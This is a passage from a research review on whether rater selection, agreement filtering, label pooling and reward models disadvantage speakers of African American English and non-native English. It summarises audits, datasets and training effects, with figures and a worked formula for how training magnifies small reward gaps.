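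Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced each country's sample by age, gender and ethnicity. *PLURAL* counts 53,988 entries from India and 32,648 from Brazil after excluding the prompts that Meta had written in advance. Because the dataset is multilingual, more raters in India or Brazil don't necessarily mean more judgments from speakers of Indian English, or more judgments of English from native Portuguese speakers.

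Some projects collect choices without recording who made them. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. Its developers are still considering whether to add optional questions about visitors, such as how familiar they are with AI. Asking raters about their language takes little effort. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether one statement follows from another, 21 raters filled in an online form with their first language and the age at which they started learning English. Most weren't native speakers, and on average they had started at about eight.

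### Language tests, experts and AI feedback

A project that requires raters to have a certain level of English can lose a group's choices before anyone rates an answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) states the usual expectation that raters should have "excellent proficiency in English". This is reasonable, since people who misunderstand an answer can't reliably judge it. But raters can be fluent without being native speakers, and the PRISM figures show that many L2 speakers are.

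Screening annotators for English proficiency removes people with limited English. They may benefit most from short sentences and common words, and a dataset without them contains few choices that reflect this need. The effect on dialect speakers depends on the test. AAE speakers are native English speakers and would pass any fair test of fluency, but they could lose marks on a grammar test that treats standard English as the only correct kind.

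*MENLO* (2025) shows how one data vendor chose its raters. The project trained models to judge whether answers in 47 languages sounded like a native speaker's. The vendor supplied three raters per language, recruited where possible from places where people commonly use the language, and all of them had to pass the vendor's own fluency test. The researchers also hired one expert for each of 43 languages after a 30-minute interview in that language, and checked the vendor's raters against the experts' ratings.

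The vendor's rules didn't require raters to be native speakers, but the task rewarded writing that sounded native. A skilled L2 rater in such a project gives higher scores to native-like text because the instructions call for it. Changing who rates would have little effect unless the instructions changed too.

Relying more on experts may also narrow the pool of raters. Experts in medicine or law can catch errors that other raters miss, but qualifications are often linked to language background. People who have studied at an English-speaking university, for example, have had years of practice in standard written English. The degree question in MultiPref and the expert ratings in *MENLO* show that researchers value such expertise, but not how it affected the mix of dialect and L2 speakers.

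Developers can also replace the raters with a model. Wang and colleagues list several public preference datasets built with proprietary models such as GPT-4, including UltraFeedback and Nectar. LLM judges have biases too. Some, for example, give lower scores to L2 essays and AAE tweets. If a judge was trained on human choices, as GPT-4 was, the tastes of the people who made those choices may carry over into datasets they never worked on.

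### Agreement with the researchers or the majority

Many projects check raters by comparing their choices with someone else's. This could affect one group of raters more than another. Suppose group A prefers one style of answer, X, to the alternative 70% of the time, and group B prefers it only 20% of the time.

A developer gives both groups a screening test of 100 comparisons. In 80 of them, one answer is plainly better, and a typical rater from either group agrees with the researchers on 68. The other 20 depend on style, and the researchers prefer X every time. The typical rater from group A agrees with them on 14 of these and scores 82 in total. The typical rater from group B agrees on 4 and scores 72. The pass mark is 75, so most of group B fails, even though its members were as good as group A's at spotting the better answer when there was one.

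To screen contractors for InstructGPT at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers in ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, with a flexible pass mark of 75%. They also scored the candidates' own written answers to sensitive prompts and asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. They asked this last question to try to make the team more varied, since OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

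There is some evidence that this screening had little effect on how raters judged large differences in quality. OpenAI hired a second set of raters from the same vendors without the test, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This result doesn't rule out an effect on smaller matters of style, because InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that raters with quite different tastes could agree on it.

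*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) shows how quickly such filters can shrink a group. For each of five languages, 15 people who said they had an advanced command of it rated how certain a model sounded. The team kept the six whose ratings best matched the researchers' own, then chose three of those six by how long they had taken, which left a fifth of the original raters. These ratings were not preference data, and the task may have had better and worse answers.

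Selecting scores by how well raters agree can have the same effect. In HelpSteer2, at least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it, and the dataset kept the three scores that agreed most. Suppose the first three scores are 4, 4 and 1, and the next two are 4 and 1. The dataset keeps the three 4s and leaves out the scores of the two people who thought the answer was poor.

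Scale AI also removed ratings by people who consistently disagreed with others, and Wang and colleagues then dropped about 10% of the samples, those on which the remaining raters still disagreed too much. In all, about half of the ratings were left out. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Part of this increase came from clearer instructions, but removing people who disagree raises agreement whether they were careless or just had different tastes.

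Wang and colleagues applied the filters because noisy ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn what makes an answer good. They also acknowledge that raters can disagree because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Their best reward model, trained on only about 10,000 pairs of answers, scored 92% on RewardBench, a test of how well such models rank answers, and led the public ranking in June 2024. A high score shows that the model agrees with the test's labels, but not whose preferences the filters removed.

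A project might also remove raters suspected of using AI. When Kirk and colleagues tried a detector on some of their participants' writing, it rated a comment they felt was clearly human as 88% likely to be machine-written.

### Pooling into one score

Even when both groups pass every check, one can still outvote the other. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the labels and group B 20%. The share of all choices that favor X is then:

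0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

A single reward model fitted to these choices scores X about 0.4 points higher than the alternative, so training favors X for everyone, including group B, whose members preferred the alternative four times out of five. Group B had the stronger preference. A reward model trained only on its choices would score X about 1.4 points lower than the alternative, while one trained only on group A's choices would score X about 0.8 points higher.

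If the two groups supplied equal numbers of labels and their preferences stayed the same, the share favoring X would be 45%, and the reward model would score X about 0.2 points lower than the alternative. X scores lower whenever group B supplies more than 40% of the labels.

A group's influence on preference data depends on its share of the labels rather than its share of the raters. In the Anthropic project, 28 people supplied most of the feedback, so a few very active raters can outweigh many occasional ones. A developer that reports how diverse its raters are, but not how much each of them contributed, omits the more important information.

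Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training, which increases the advantage of the larger group. If three raters drawn at random from the mixed pool each have a 60% chance of choosing X, the majority will choose X about 65% of the time. The reward model then learns a stronger preference for X than the raters had.

Pooling the groups' ratings does less harm if their prompts differ. A reward model's input includes both the prompt and the answer, so if group B writes its prompts in a recognizable dialect and rates the replies, the model could learn to score those replies by group B's preferences. This can't happen if raters mostly rate replies to other people's prompts, as they did for InstructGPT and HelpSteer2.

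Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how real reward models handle disagreement among raters. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored one answer 1.57 points above the other when raters had agreed, and still 1.34 points above when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on each rater's scores separately did not solve the problem. The researchers propose reward models that predict a spread of opinions instead of a single score.

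PRISM gives an example of how an average can hide a minority's loss. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of participants choose one chatbot for the whole U.S. population. When 100 white participants chose, the population as a whole tended to like the choice at least as much as when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular chatbot was the top choice only 45% of the time among people who saw it alongside up to three others. The groups in the simulation differed by race, not language, so it illustrates the effect of pooling preferences but doesn't show that L2 or dialect speakers lose from it.

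### Do raters with different language backgrounds choose differently?

Language tests, agreement checks and pooling can bias a reward model against a group only if that group's choices differ from everyone else's. Raters do often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and, after restoring ratings left out of the published version, 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

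The researchers also read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting and unclear prompts were also common. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste, not raters' mistakes, which makes it riskier to treat a dissenting rater as a bad one.

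Some of these tastes could plausibly depend on language. A reader with limited English might prefer a shorter answer, or one with headings that make it easier to follow. But the categories describe the answers, not the people who disagreed about them, so they don't show whether L2 speakers tended to prefer the same answers.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct comparison in *NLPositionality*. They asked volunteers around the world to judge whether behavior described in text was socially acceptable and whether text was hate speech. They then compared the answers with existing datasets' labels and existing models' predictions. On both tasks, non-native English speakers were among the groups whose answers matched least well.

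This shows that L2 speakers can be a minority whose judgments differ from the recorded ones, but not that their English caused the difference. They mostly live in different countries from native speakers, and people in different countries may disagree about what is polite or hateful regardless of language. Neither task involved choosing between chatbot answers, and we can't infer from a disagreement about hate speech who prefers plain or formal sentences.

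PRISM does involve chatbot answers, and its model rankings changed with the participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Llama model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. But only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, mostly in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

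Participants also chose their own topics, and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. The researchers reduced this effect by using equal numbers of each type of conversation for every participant. They also found cases in which people had asked almost the same question and still rated the answers differently. Topic is therefore less likely to explain all the differences in ratings, but the effect of region still can't be separated from those of culture, religion and language.

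PRISM could support a better test because its public data link every rating to the participant's self-rated English, but the main published analyses compare people by region, gender, age, ethnicity and religion instead. Participants as a whole gave fluent, factual and helpful answers average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, which suggests that L2 and native speakers share some priorities. Four in ten participants were L2 speakers, so it is unlikely that most of them were indifferent to how well an answer was written.

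Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied differences between and within countries on a much larger scale. Before collecting the Community Alignment data, they had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, some of which expressed different values. Professional translators translated the prompts and answers into each country's language. People's preferences varied widely within every country, and a substantial number favored each side of the two main value divides.

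Nationality is a poor guide to what a particular rater will choose, and language background may be no better. The survey can't separate the effects of the two. People in France read French and people in Brazil read Portuguese, so any difference between them could be due to language, country or culture. India was the only country where participants read in either of two languages, Hindi or English, and people who choose English there probably also differ in schooling and income from those who choose Hindi.

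None of these results isolates the effect of a rater's first language. A fair test would show the same English answers to native and L2 speakers who live in the same country and have similar schooling. For dialects, researchers would need matched pairs of answers and raters who say they speak the dialect, such as AAE. There is no sign of such a comparison in the descriptions of the five datasets.

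Hiring more dialect speakers might not change the data much, because raters can only choose from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the survey's prompts in English. When one model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, such as religion or respect for custom. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. They didn't test varieties of English, but the same problem could arise there. If every answer is in standard English, a rater who would have preferred a reply in AAE can't choose one.

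## Do reward models score dialect and non-native English lower?

A reward model can learn to score a dialect lower even if no rater meant to penalize it. Two audits have tested for this with matched pairs of texts, mainly in African American English (AAE) and standard English. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models gave lower scores to answers converted into AAE by a set of rules, but the results for AAE written by people varied from model to model. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten mostly newer reward models and found small gaps that changed direction from one subject to another. We know of no comparable audit of non-native English.

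### Ranking answers in AAE

Mire and colleagues used RewardBench, a test in which each item has a prompt and two answers, one labeled as better. Human raters supplied some of the labels. For other items, the benchmark's designers paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model and labeled the strong model's answer as better. Mire and colleagues removed items with programming code, which left 1,843 of the 2,985 items, and converted the prompts and both answers into AAE.

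All 17 models ranked the AAE versions less accurately. On the original items, the models scored the better answer higher 70% to 89% of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the AAE versions, with drops of 1 to 7 points across models. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

In one example, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In standard English, the reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but in AAE it gave the higher score to an answer that read "1234". A reward model only scores answers, but training a chatbot on such scores would push it toward the worse reply.

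This example also shows a weakness in the test. The conversion rules changed many words in the refusal but could not change "1234". In three of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues print, the worse answer shows no sign of the conversion, while the better one has new spellings and grammar. If a reward model deducts a little for each odd spelling, a long answer loses more than a short one, and the ranking can flip even if the model understands the AAE.

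The conversion may also change which answer is better. In one item, the correct answer to 45 divided by 9 became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." Without "is", the two numbers sit side by side, which makes the answer hard to read in any variety of English. In another item, "manage any negative feelings" became "manned any negative feelings". Mire and colleagues looked at a limited number of examples and thought the original labels still held, but they don't report asking AAE speakers to rank the converted answers.

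A loss of 4 points is not unusual when someone rewords a test. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase RewardBench's prompts and answers without changing their meaning or style. A reward model they trained in the standard way lost 5 points of accuracy on ordinary chat, about 7 on harder chat and about 12 on safety questions. Ten leading reward models also lost accuracy on texts with natural-looking changes such as paraphrases and typos.

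These figures aren't strictly comparable with the AAE results, because the models and the mix of items differ. But they make it hard to attribute the loss of accuracy to AAE in particular, since reward models seem to become less accurate with almost any change of wording. Even if the loss isn't specific to AAE, it still puts people who write in AAE at a disadvantage.

### Scoring the same answer in two varieties

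Mire and colleagues then compared each answer's scores before and after conversion. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 and an average of about 0.68, which is moderate to large.

The results were very different for the 2,365 human-written pairs. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most effects were small.

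| Texts compared | Models that scored standard English higher | Models that scored AAE higher | Effect sizes (positive means standard English scored higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before and after conversion | 17 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written pairs without prompts | 6 | 9 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Two replies to an AAE prompt | 17 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Two replies to a standard English prompt | 17 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

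The kind of reward model made some difference. Five of the 17 are chatbots trained with direct preference optimization. They have no separate scoring layer, so the researchers calculated a score from how much more likely preference training had made each text. Four of these five scored human-written AAE higher, including the three models with the largest effects in that direction. Among the other 12 models, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

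The researchers also calculated how reward scores correlated with each text's resemblance to AAE, as estimated by a classifier built from tweets and census data. A negative correlation means that texts more like AAE scored lower. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite meaning, but the caption of the results table and the paper's conclusions support this one.) On the human-written texts, nine correlations were negative and eight were positive. On the RewardBench texts, 11 were negative, five were positive and one was about zero. Even the strongest negative correlation, −0.32, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores. These correlations compare texts on different subjects, so they are weaker evidence than matched pairs.

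The last two rows of the table are from the steering test. After an AAE prompt, all 17 models scored the standard English reply higher than the AAE one. Training a chatbot on these scores would encourage it to reply in standard English whether or not the user wants that.

The user's dialect hardly affected this preference. The average effect in favor of the standard reply was about 0.57 after an AAE prompt and 0.62 after a standard one. So the steering seems to be mostly the same penalty that converted answers receive in general. If that penalty is partly a response to strange writing, so is the steering.

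### Is it the dialect or the odd writing?

The classifier's estimates suggest that the converted answers don't closely resemble natural AAE. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average AAE rating was about 0.06 for RewardBench's original answers and 0.10 for the converted ones. It was 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts and 0.19 for their standard versions. The difference is much larger in the human-written pairs, yet only the converted answers produced a consistent penalty. If AAE itself were the main cause, the human-written pairs should have shown at least as clear a penalty.

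The grammar rules are fairly reliable individually. Three AAE speakers judged samples of the changes, and a majority found each rule's output acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. But a long answer contains many changes, and if ten changes each had an independent 91.4% chance of being acceptable, all ten would be acceptable only about 41% of the time. The respelling rules add forms such as "eat otha" for "each other". Mire and colleagues' main results use both sets together, so they don't show how much of the penalty comes from AAE grammar and how much from unusual spelling.

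Reward models are sensitive to other harmless changes. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models on chat questions. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to measure the probability that each model assigned to the better of two answers, before and after changing the text. Replacing key words in the answers with synonyms significantly lowered this probability for 20 models, and adding typos to the prompt lowered it for 11. None of the changes imitated a dialect or L2 English, so the results don't show whether AAE disturbs reward models more than other changes do.

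The test on human-written pairs, which came without prompts, could also have missed a real penalty. Mire and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to how little these texts resemble preference data, and give more weight to the converted answers.

The datasets also differ in which version is the original, which could affect the scores. In RewardBench, the AAE text is a rewrite of the standard text. With the tweets, the AAE text is usually the original, and a person rewrote it in standard English. Rewriting in either direction can make a text less natural, so a reward model that favors natural writing would tend to score standard English higher in RewardBench and AAE higher in the tweets. The results roughly match this pattern, although six models still scored the standard English versions of the tweets higher.

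The converted answers probably overstate the penalty on AAE as people write it, but the tweets don't rule out a penalty. Resolving this would require prompts and answers written by AAE speakers, paired with standard English versions. Mire and colleagues call for such a dataset.

### Newer reward models and AAE questions

Elle compared the scores that ten reward models gave the same correct answer when the question was in standard English and when it was in AAE. The questions came from ReDial, a set of 1,200 reasoning problems written in both dialects. The models have between 3 and 70 billion parameters and come from Skywork, QRM and the research institute AI2.

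Of the eight models with a significant gap, five scored the answer higher after the standard question and three scored it higher after the AAE question. The effect sizes in the table are each model's t statistic divided by the square root of the number of problems (1,200).

| Reward model and the language model behind it | Effect size (positive means the standard question scored higher) |
|---|---|
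| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.42 |
| AI2, Llama 8B base | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 0.22 |
| QRM, Llama 8B | 0.14 |
| AI2, Llama 70B | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Skywork, Llama 3B | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −0.09 |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | −0.10 |
| AI2, Llama 8B instruct | −0.31 |

The gap also depended on the subject. Across all ten models, the standard version scored an average of 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems. The AAE version scored slightly higher on logic and planning problems, by 0.08 and 0.14 points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics. No subject's effect size exceeded 0.25. Elle describes the models' dialect bias as "incoherent", and these results don't fit a uniform penalty for AAE.

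Elle's results don't contradict Mire and colleagues' because the two audits measured different things. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to an AAE question, it still ranks those answers in the same order, and a standard reply still outscores an AAE one by the same margin. Elle scored only the correct answer to each problem, so the test can't show whether the models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the question was in AAE.

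A shift that applies to a whole question could still matter, for example if a developer filters training data by keeping only answers that score above a fixed level. If the reward model scores AAE questions lower, this filter would remove more of their answers.

Elle's audit therefore only partly answers the objection that Mire and colleagues tested old models. It shows that newer reward models still respond to dialect, but it doesn't repeat the comparison of AAE and standard answers. Newer models also aren't always less sensitive to wording. In Zang and colleagues' test, synonyms had their largest effect, 0.45, on a second-generation Skywork model, listed in Elle's table as "Skywork, Llama 8B".

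### Single words out of context

Elle also tested whether reward models penalize dialect words in isolation, using a method from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which Elle co-wrote. The researchers choose a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model then scores every token in its vocabulary (the words and pieces of words it processes as single units) as the complete answer, and the researchers rank the results. Because every token is scored, they don't have to guess in advance which words a model might favor.

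Earlier work used this prompt to test two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

For dialects, Elle collected tokens that appeared only in the dialect versions of matched texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens that appeared only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The ten reward models scored each token as an answer to a nearly identical question about the greatest thing ever. The dialect tokens scored higher on average, with an effect size of about 0.27.

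Elle ran the comparison for five dialects. The effect was largest for Singaporean and Chicano English (about 0.4) and smaller for AAE (0.24) and Appalachian English (0.13). It was close to zero for Indian English because one model strongly favored the standard tokens while most of the others slightly favored the dialect ones.

This makes it unlikely that the models just subtract points whenever a dialect word appears, but it doesn't show that they favor dialects. "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question, and many standard tokens came from the formal wording of exercises, while many AAE tokens came from casual tweets. The casual words may have scored higher because they fit a casual question better. A word that scores well alone can also lower the score of a long answer in which it seems out of place.

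### Where a dialect preference could come from

The most obvious explanation is that reward models' training data contains hardly any AAE. For 13 of the 17 models, Mire and colleagues were able to sample up to 30,000 entries from each public preference dataset used to train the models and run the same classifier on the samples. The average AAE rating of the training data was between 0.05 and 0.08.

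The true share of texts in AAE may be close to zero rather than 5% to 8%, because the classifier gives about the same rating to RewardBench's ordinary standard English answers. But the classifier was trained on tweets, so it could also miss AAE in more formal writing.

A lack of AAE in the training data could plausibly make a reward model less accurate on it, but these datasets are too similar to test the idea. The four models whose training data had the same rating, 0.07, lost between 2 and 7 points of accuracy on AAE. A better test would be to train the same reward model with and without added AAE and compare the results.

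A reward model's preferences may also come from the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The same difference already existed in the underlying language models.

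With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even with that many, reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

These experiments show that a reward model can keep a preference its raters never expressed, though none of them involved dialects. A bias against AAE could therefore, in principle, survive from the earlier training on internet text. In that case, changing the raters might not be enough to remove it.

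Mire and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model's dialect preference depends on both the underlying model and the preference data. Two of their reward models used the same preference data but different underlying models, Mistral and Gemma. On the human-written pairs, the Mistral one slightly favored standard English (0.08) and the Gemma one favored AAE (0.17). Four others started from the same Llama model but used different data, with effects ranging from 0.25 in favor of standard English to 0.26 in favor of AAE. In Elle's audit, AI2's reward model scored standard English questions higher when it started from the base version of Llama 8B, and AAE questions higher when it started from the version Meta had trained to follow instructions.

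Elle also looked for effects of dialect at other stages of a language model's development. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, used slightly more tokens per word for AAE tweets than for the standard versions. This difference can't explain much of the effect of dialect, because the tokenizers used fewer tokens for Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English. Elle also gave nine models the reasoning problems split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. The accuracy gap between AAE and standard English grew in five models and shrank in four.

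Another experiment compared gradients, which describe how training on a text would change a model's parameters. If a model learned mainly from a problem's content, the AAE and standard English versions of the same problem should have similar gradients. Across nine models, the average similarity between the two versions was 0.35, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction. Two unrelated problems in standard English had a similarity of 0.57. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard English problem changed its gradient about as much as rewriting it in AAE.

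The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and may have shared wording and layout, which would make their gradients more alike. Elle didn't train any models, so the experiment doesn't show that these differences lead to biased reward scores.

Elle had eight chat models solve the ReDial problems with and without step-by-step reasoning. All of them did worse in AAE under both conditions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points overall. The most accurate model, a version of Qwen, fell from 92.3% to 87.9% when it reasoned step by step.

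### How training can magnify a small gap

A small difference in reward scores can strongly affect what a chatbot writes. Suppose a reward model scores a standard English reply 0.3 points above an AAE reply with the same content. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means raters would choose the standard version 57% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, a number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reached the best possible result, the probability of each reply y to a prompt x would be:

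P(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

P_start is the probability that the starting model gives the reply, r is the reply's reward score, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies to the prompt add up to 1. Christian and colleagues give the same formula but use the reciprocal of β, so a β of 0.1 here is 10 in theirs.

To compare two replies to the same prompt, divide one probability by the other. Z(x) cancels out, which leaves:

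new odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / β)

With a gap of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(3), or about 20. If the starting model was equally likely to write either version, the trained chatbot would write the standard one about 95% of the time. If the user asked for AAE and the starting model wrote the AAE version 80% of the time, the trained chatbot would write it only about 17% of the time.

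The result depends heavily on β. With a β of 1, the multiplier is 1.35, so a chatbot that started at 50:50 would write the standard version 57% of the time, which is how often the raters preferred it. With a β of 0.05, the multiplier is about 400.

Under this formula, a small preference for standard English has the most influence when the replies are otherwise about equally good. If better advice added a full point to the AAE reply's score, that reply would still lead by 0.7 points, and training would strongly favor it.

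Training usually stops before it reaches this theoretical optimum, so the multiplier of 20 is an illustration rather than a forecast. The formula uses gaps measured in reward points, so it would also be wrong to plug in Mire and colleagues' effect sizes. An effect size of 0.5 could be a tenth of a point for one reward model and several points for another.

There is some direct evidence that a reward model's sensitivity to wording affects the model it trains. With each of ten reward models, Zang and colleagues trained two copies of the same small Llama model, one on clean text and one on text with changes such as typing errors and synonyms. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the second copy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The researchers didn't test dialects, and they picked five sensitive and five robust reward models, which tends to make a correlation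 look stronger than it would across a full range.

### The missing test of non-native English

The claim that reward models penalize non-native writers is inferred from the dialect audits and from tests of LLM judges. Some of those judges gave lower scores to essays with non-native phrasing. Three other studies examine closely related questions but don't answer this one.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tests whether reward models treat writers from different academic disciplines equally. It uses the titles and abstracts of 2,000 research papers from each of eight fields, including physics and economics. Many of the writers were probably non-native English speakers, but comparing fields can't show whether reward models treat them differently from native speakers.

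*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compares reward scores across languages, but a reward model that gives high scores to Hindi text may still give low scores to English written by Hindi speakers.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) does concern L2 English, but it didn't measure reward scores. The researchers used rules to insert errors into English test questions, following patterns in collections of real learner writing, and measured how the errors affected language models' social biases. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the errors looked realistic, either by asking people or by comparing them with text by L2 writers.

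The dialect audits are a weak basis for predicting how reward models score L2 English. The clearest penalty they found is on rule-generated AAE, and much of it may be due to odd spelling. Learner English has different features, such as unusual word choices and missing articles. Zang and colleagues' results on synonyms and typing errors make it plausible that these features also affect reward models' scores, but they don't show that L2 writers would be penalized more than other people who make typing errors.

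Models that score second-language (L2) essays don't always give low scores. Gayed describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 human-scored TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, then tested it on 880 others by the same groups on the same topics. The model scored all four groups more leniently than the human raters did, especially the German speakers. Most reward models, however, aren't trained on essays like these, because the answers in preference data usually come from chatbots that write fluent English.

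For the same reason, a test of L2 English should probably focus on the user's prompts. Chatbots receive prompts from L2 writers all the time, but rarely have to choose between a fluent reply and one with a learner's mistakes. Researchers could take real prompts by L2 writers, make a copy of each with the English corrected, and pair both versions with the same good answer and the same bad answer. If the reward model scored the bad answer higher more often with the uncorrected prompts, its training signals would be less reliable for L2 writers' questions. Corrections can make an unclear question clearer, so people would also need to confirm that both versions ask for the same thing.

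## Does the bias reach finished chatbots and their users?

A reward model's bias affects users only if training passes it on to the chatbot, and this doesn't always happen. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used the reward model behind the chatbot Starling to score opinions about 181 countries, such as which one has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched the views of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 across the countries in the poll. But Starling's own preferences stayed close to those of the language model it was trained from, probably because few of the training prompts involved opinions about countries.

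Dialect is also rare in training prompts. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, used software to detect dialect features in the prompts of two public preference datasets, and it flagged only 0.81% and 0.64% of them. Those figures may be too high, because the software tends to flag dialect in users' requests where there is none. So low reward scores for AAE don't prove that chatbots treat AAE speakers worse, and researchers have to test the chatbots to find out.

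### Before and after preference training

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference training usually follows. Some developers of open models have released a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers can see when a bias appears.

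Ryan and colleagues tested such copies on transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player gave hints about a secret word, and the model had to guess it from the conversation. The base models were right only about 5% or 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. After the later stages, the models improved with all three dialects but most with American English, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points.

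Most of this gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning. One version of Mistral gained 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Preference training changed the results much less. Its clearest effect was a further gain on American English for the chatbot Zephyr.

These results suggest that the example answers mattered more than the choices between answers. But the base models guessed so few words that a dialect gap would have been hard to detect. They may already have understood American English better but been unable to play the game. The conversations also weren't matched pairs, so some groups of players may have given easier hints.

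The study also provides little evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four chatbots. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on people's preferences, but Meta hasn't released the version of the model from just before that training, so outsiders can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the stage before it.

Preference training may also improve what a model says about a group without changing how it reacts to the group's dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models tweets in AAE and standard English and measured how strongly the models associated the writers with adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The researchers call bias against the AAE writers covert prejudice because the prompt never mentions race. They measured overt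 prejudice by asking explicitly about African Americans.

They then compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. GPT-3.5's overt associations were much more favorable, but its covert ones were still negative and not significantly different from GPT-3's (−1.03 versus −1.15 on a scale from −2 to 2). The test was small, with nine versions of the prompt for each model, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback training between the two. Still, a developer who only asked GPT-3.5 about race could easily have concluded that it was no longer prejudiced.

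Covert prejudice can also affect decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the adjective test with Appalachian English and with noisy text, and the results suggest that a general dislike of dialects or of unusual writing does not explain the prejudice against AAE.

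Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested the effect of preference training more directly by doing the training themselves on the base model Llama 3 8B. They used three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), a similar method called ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. The preference data came from Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers.

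None of the three methods changed the model's covert associations much. Before training, Llama 3 had an unusual pattern of linking both very flattering and very unflattering traits to AAE and neutral traits to standard English. The trained versions had roughly the same pattern. Mistral started with a different pattern and mostly kept it after DPO.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 samples of the preference data into AAE and trained Llama 3 on those. This made the model associate traits in general a little more with AAE, but the pattern remained. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more training, came closer to treating flattering and unflattering traits alike, but it linked most traits of both kinds more strongly to standard English. The extra training seems to have replaced one bias with another.

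It seems safer to draw a narrower conclusion from Barnhart and colleagues' results than the one they draw about the limits of preference training. Their data rewarded harmless answers, not equal treatment of dialects, so there was little reason to expect training on it to remove a dialect bias. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, and training the whole model might have changed more.

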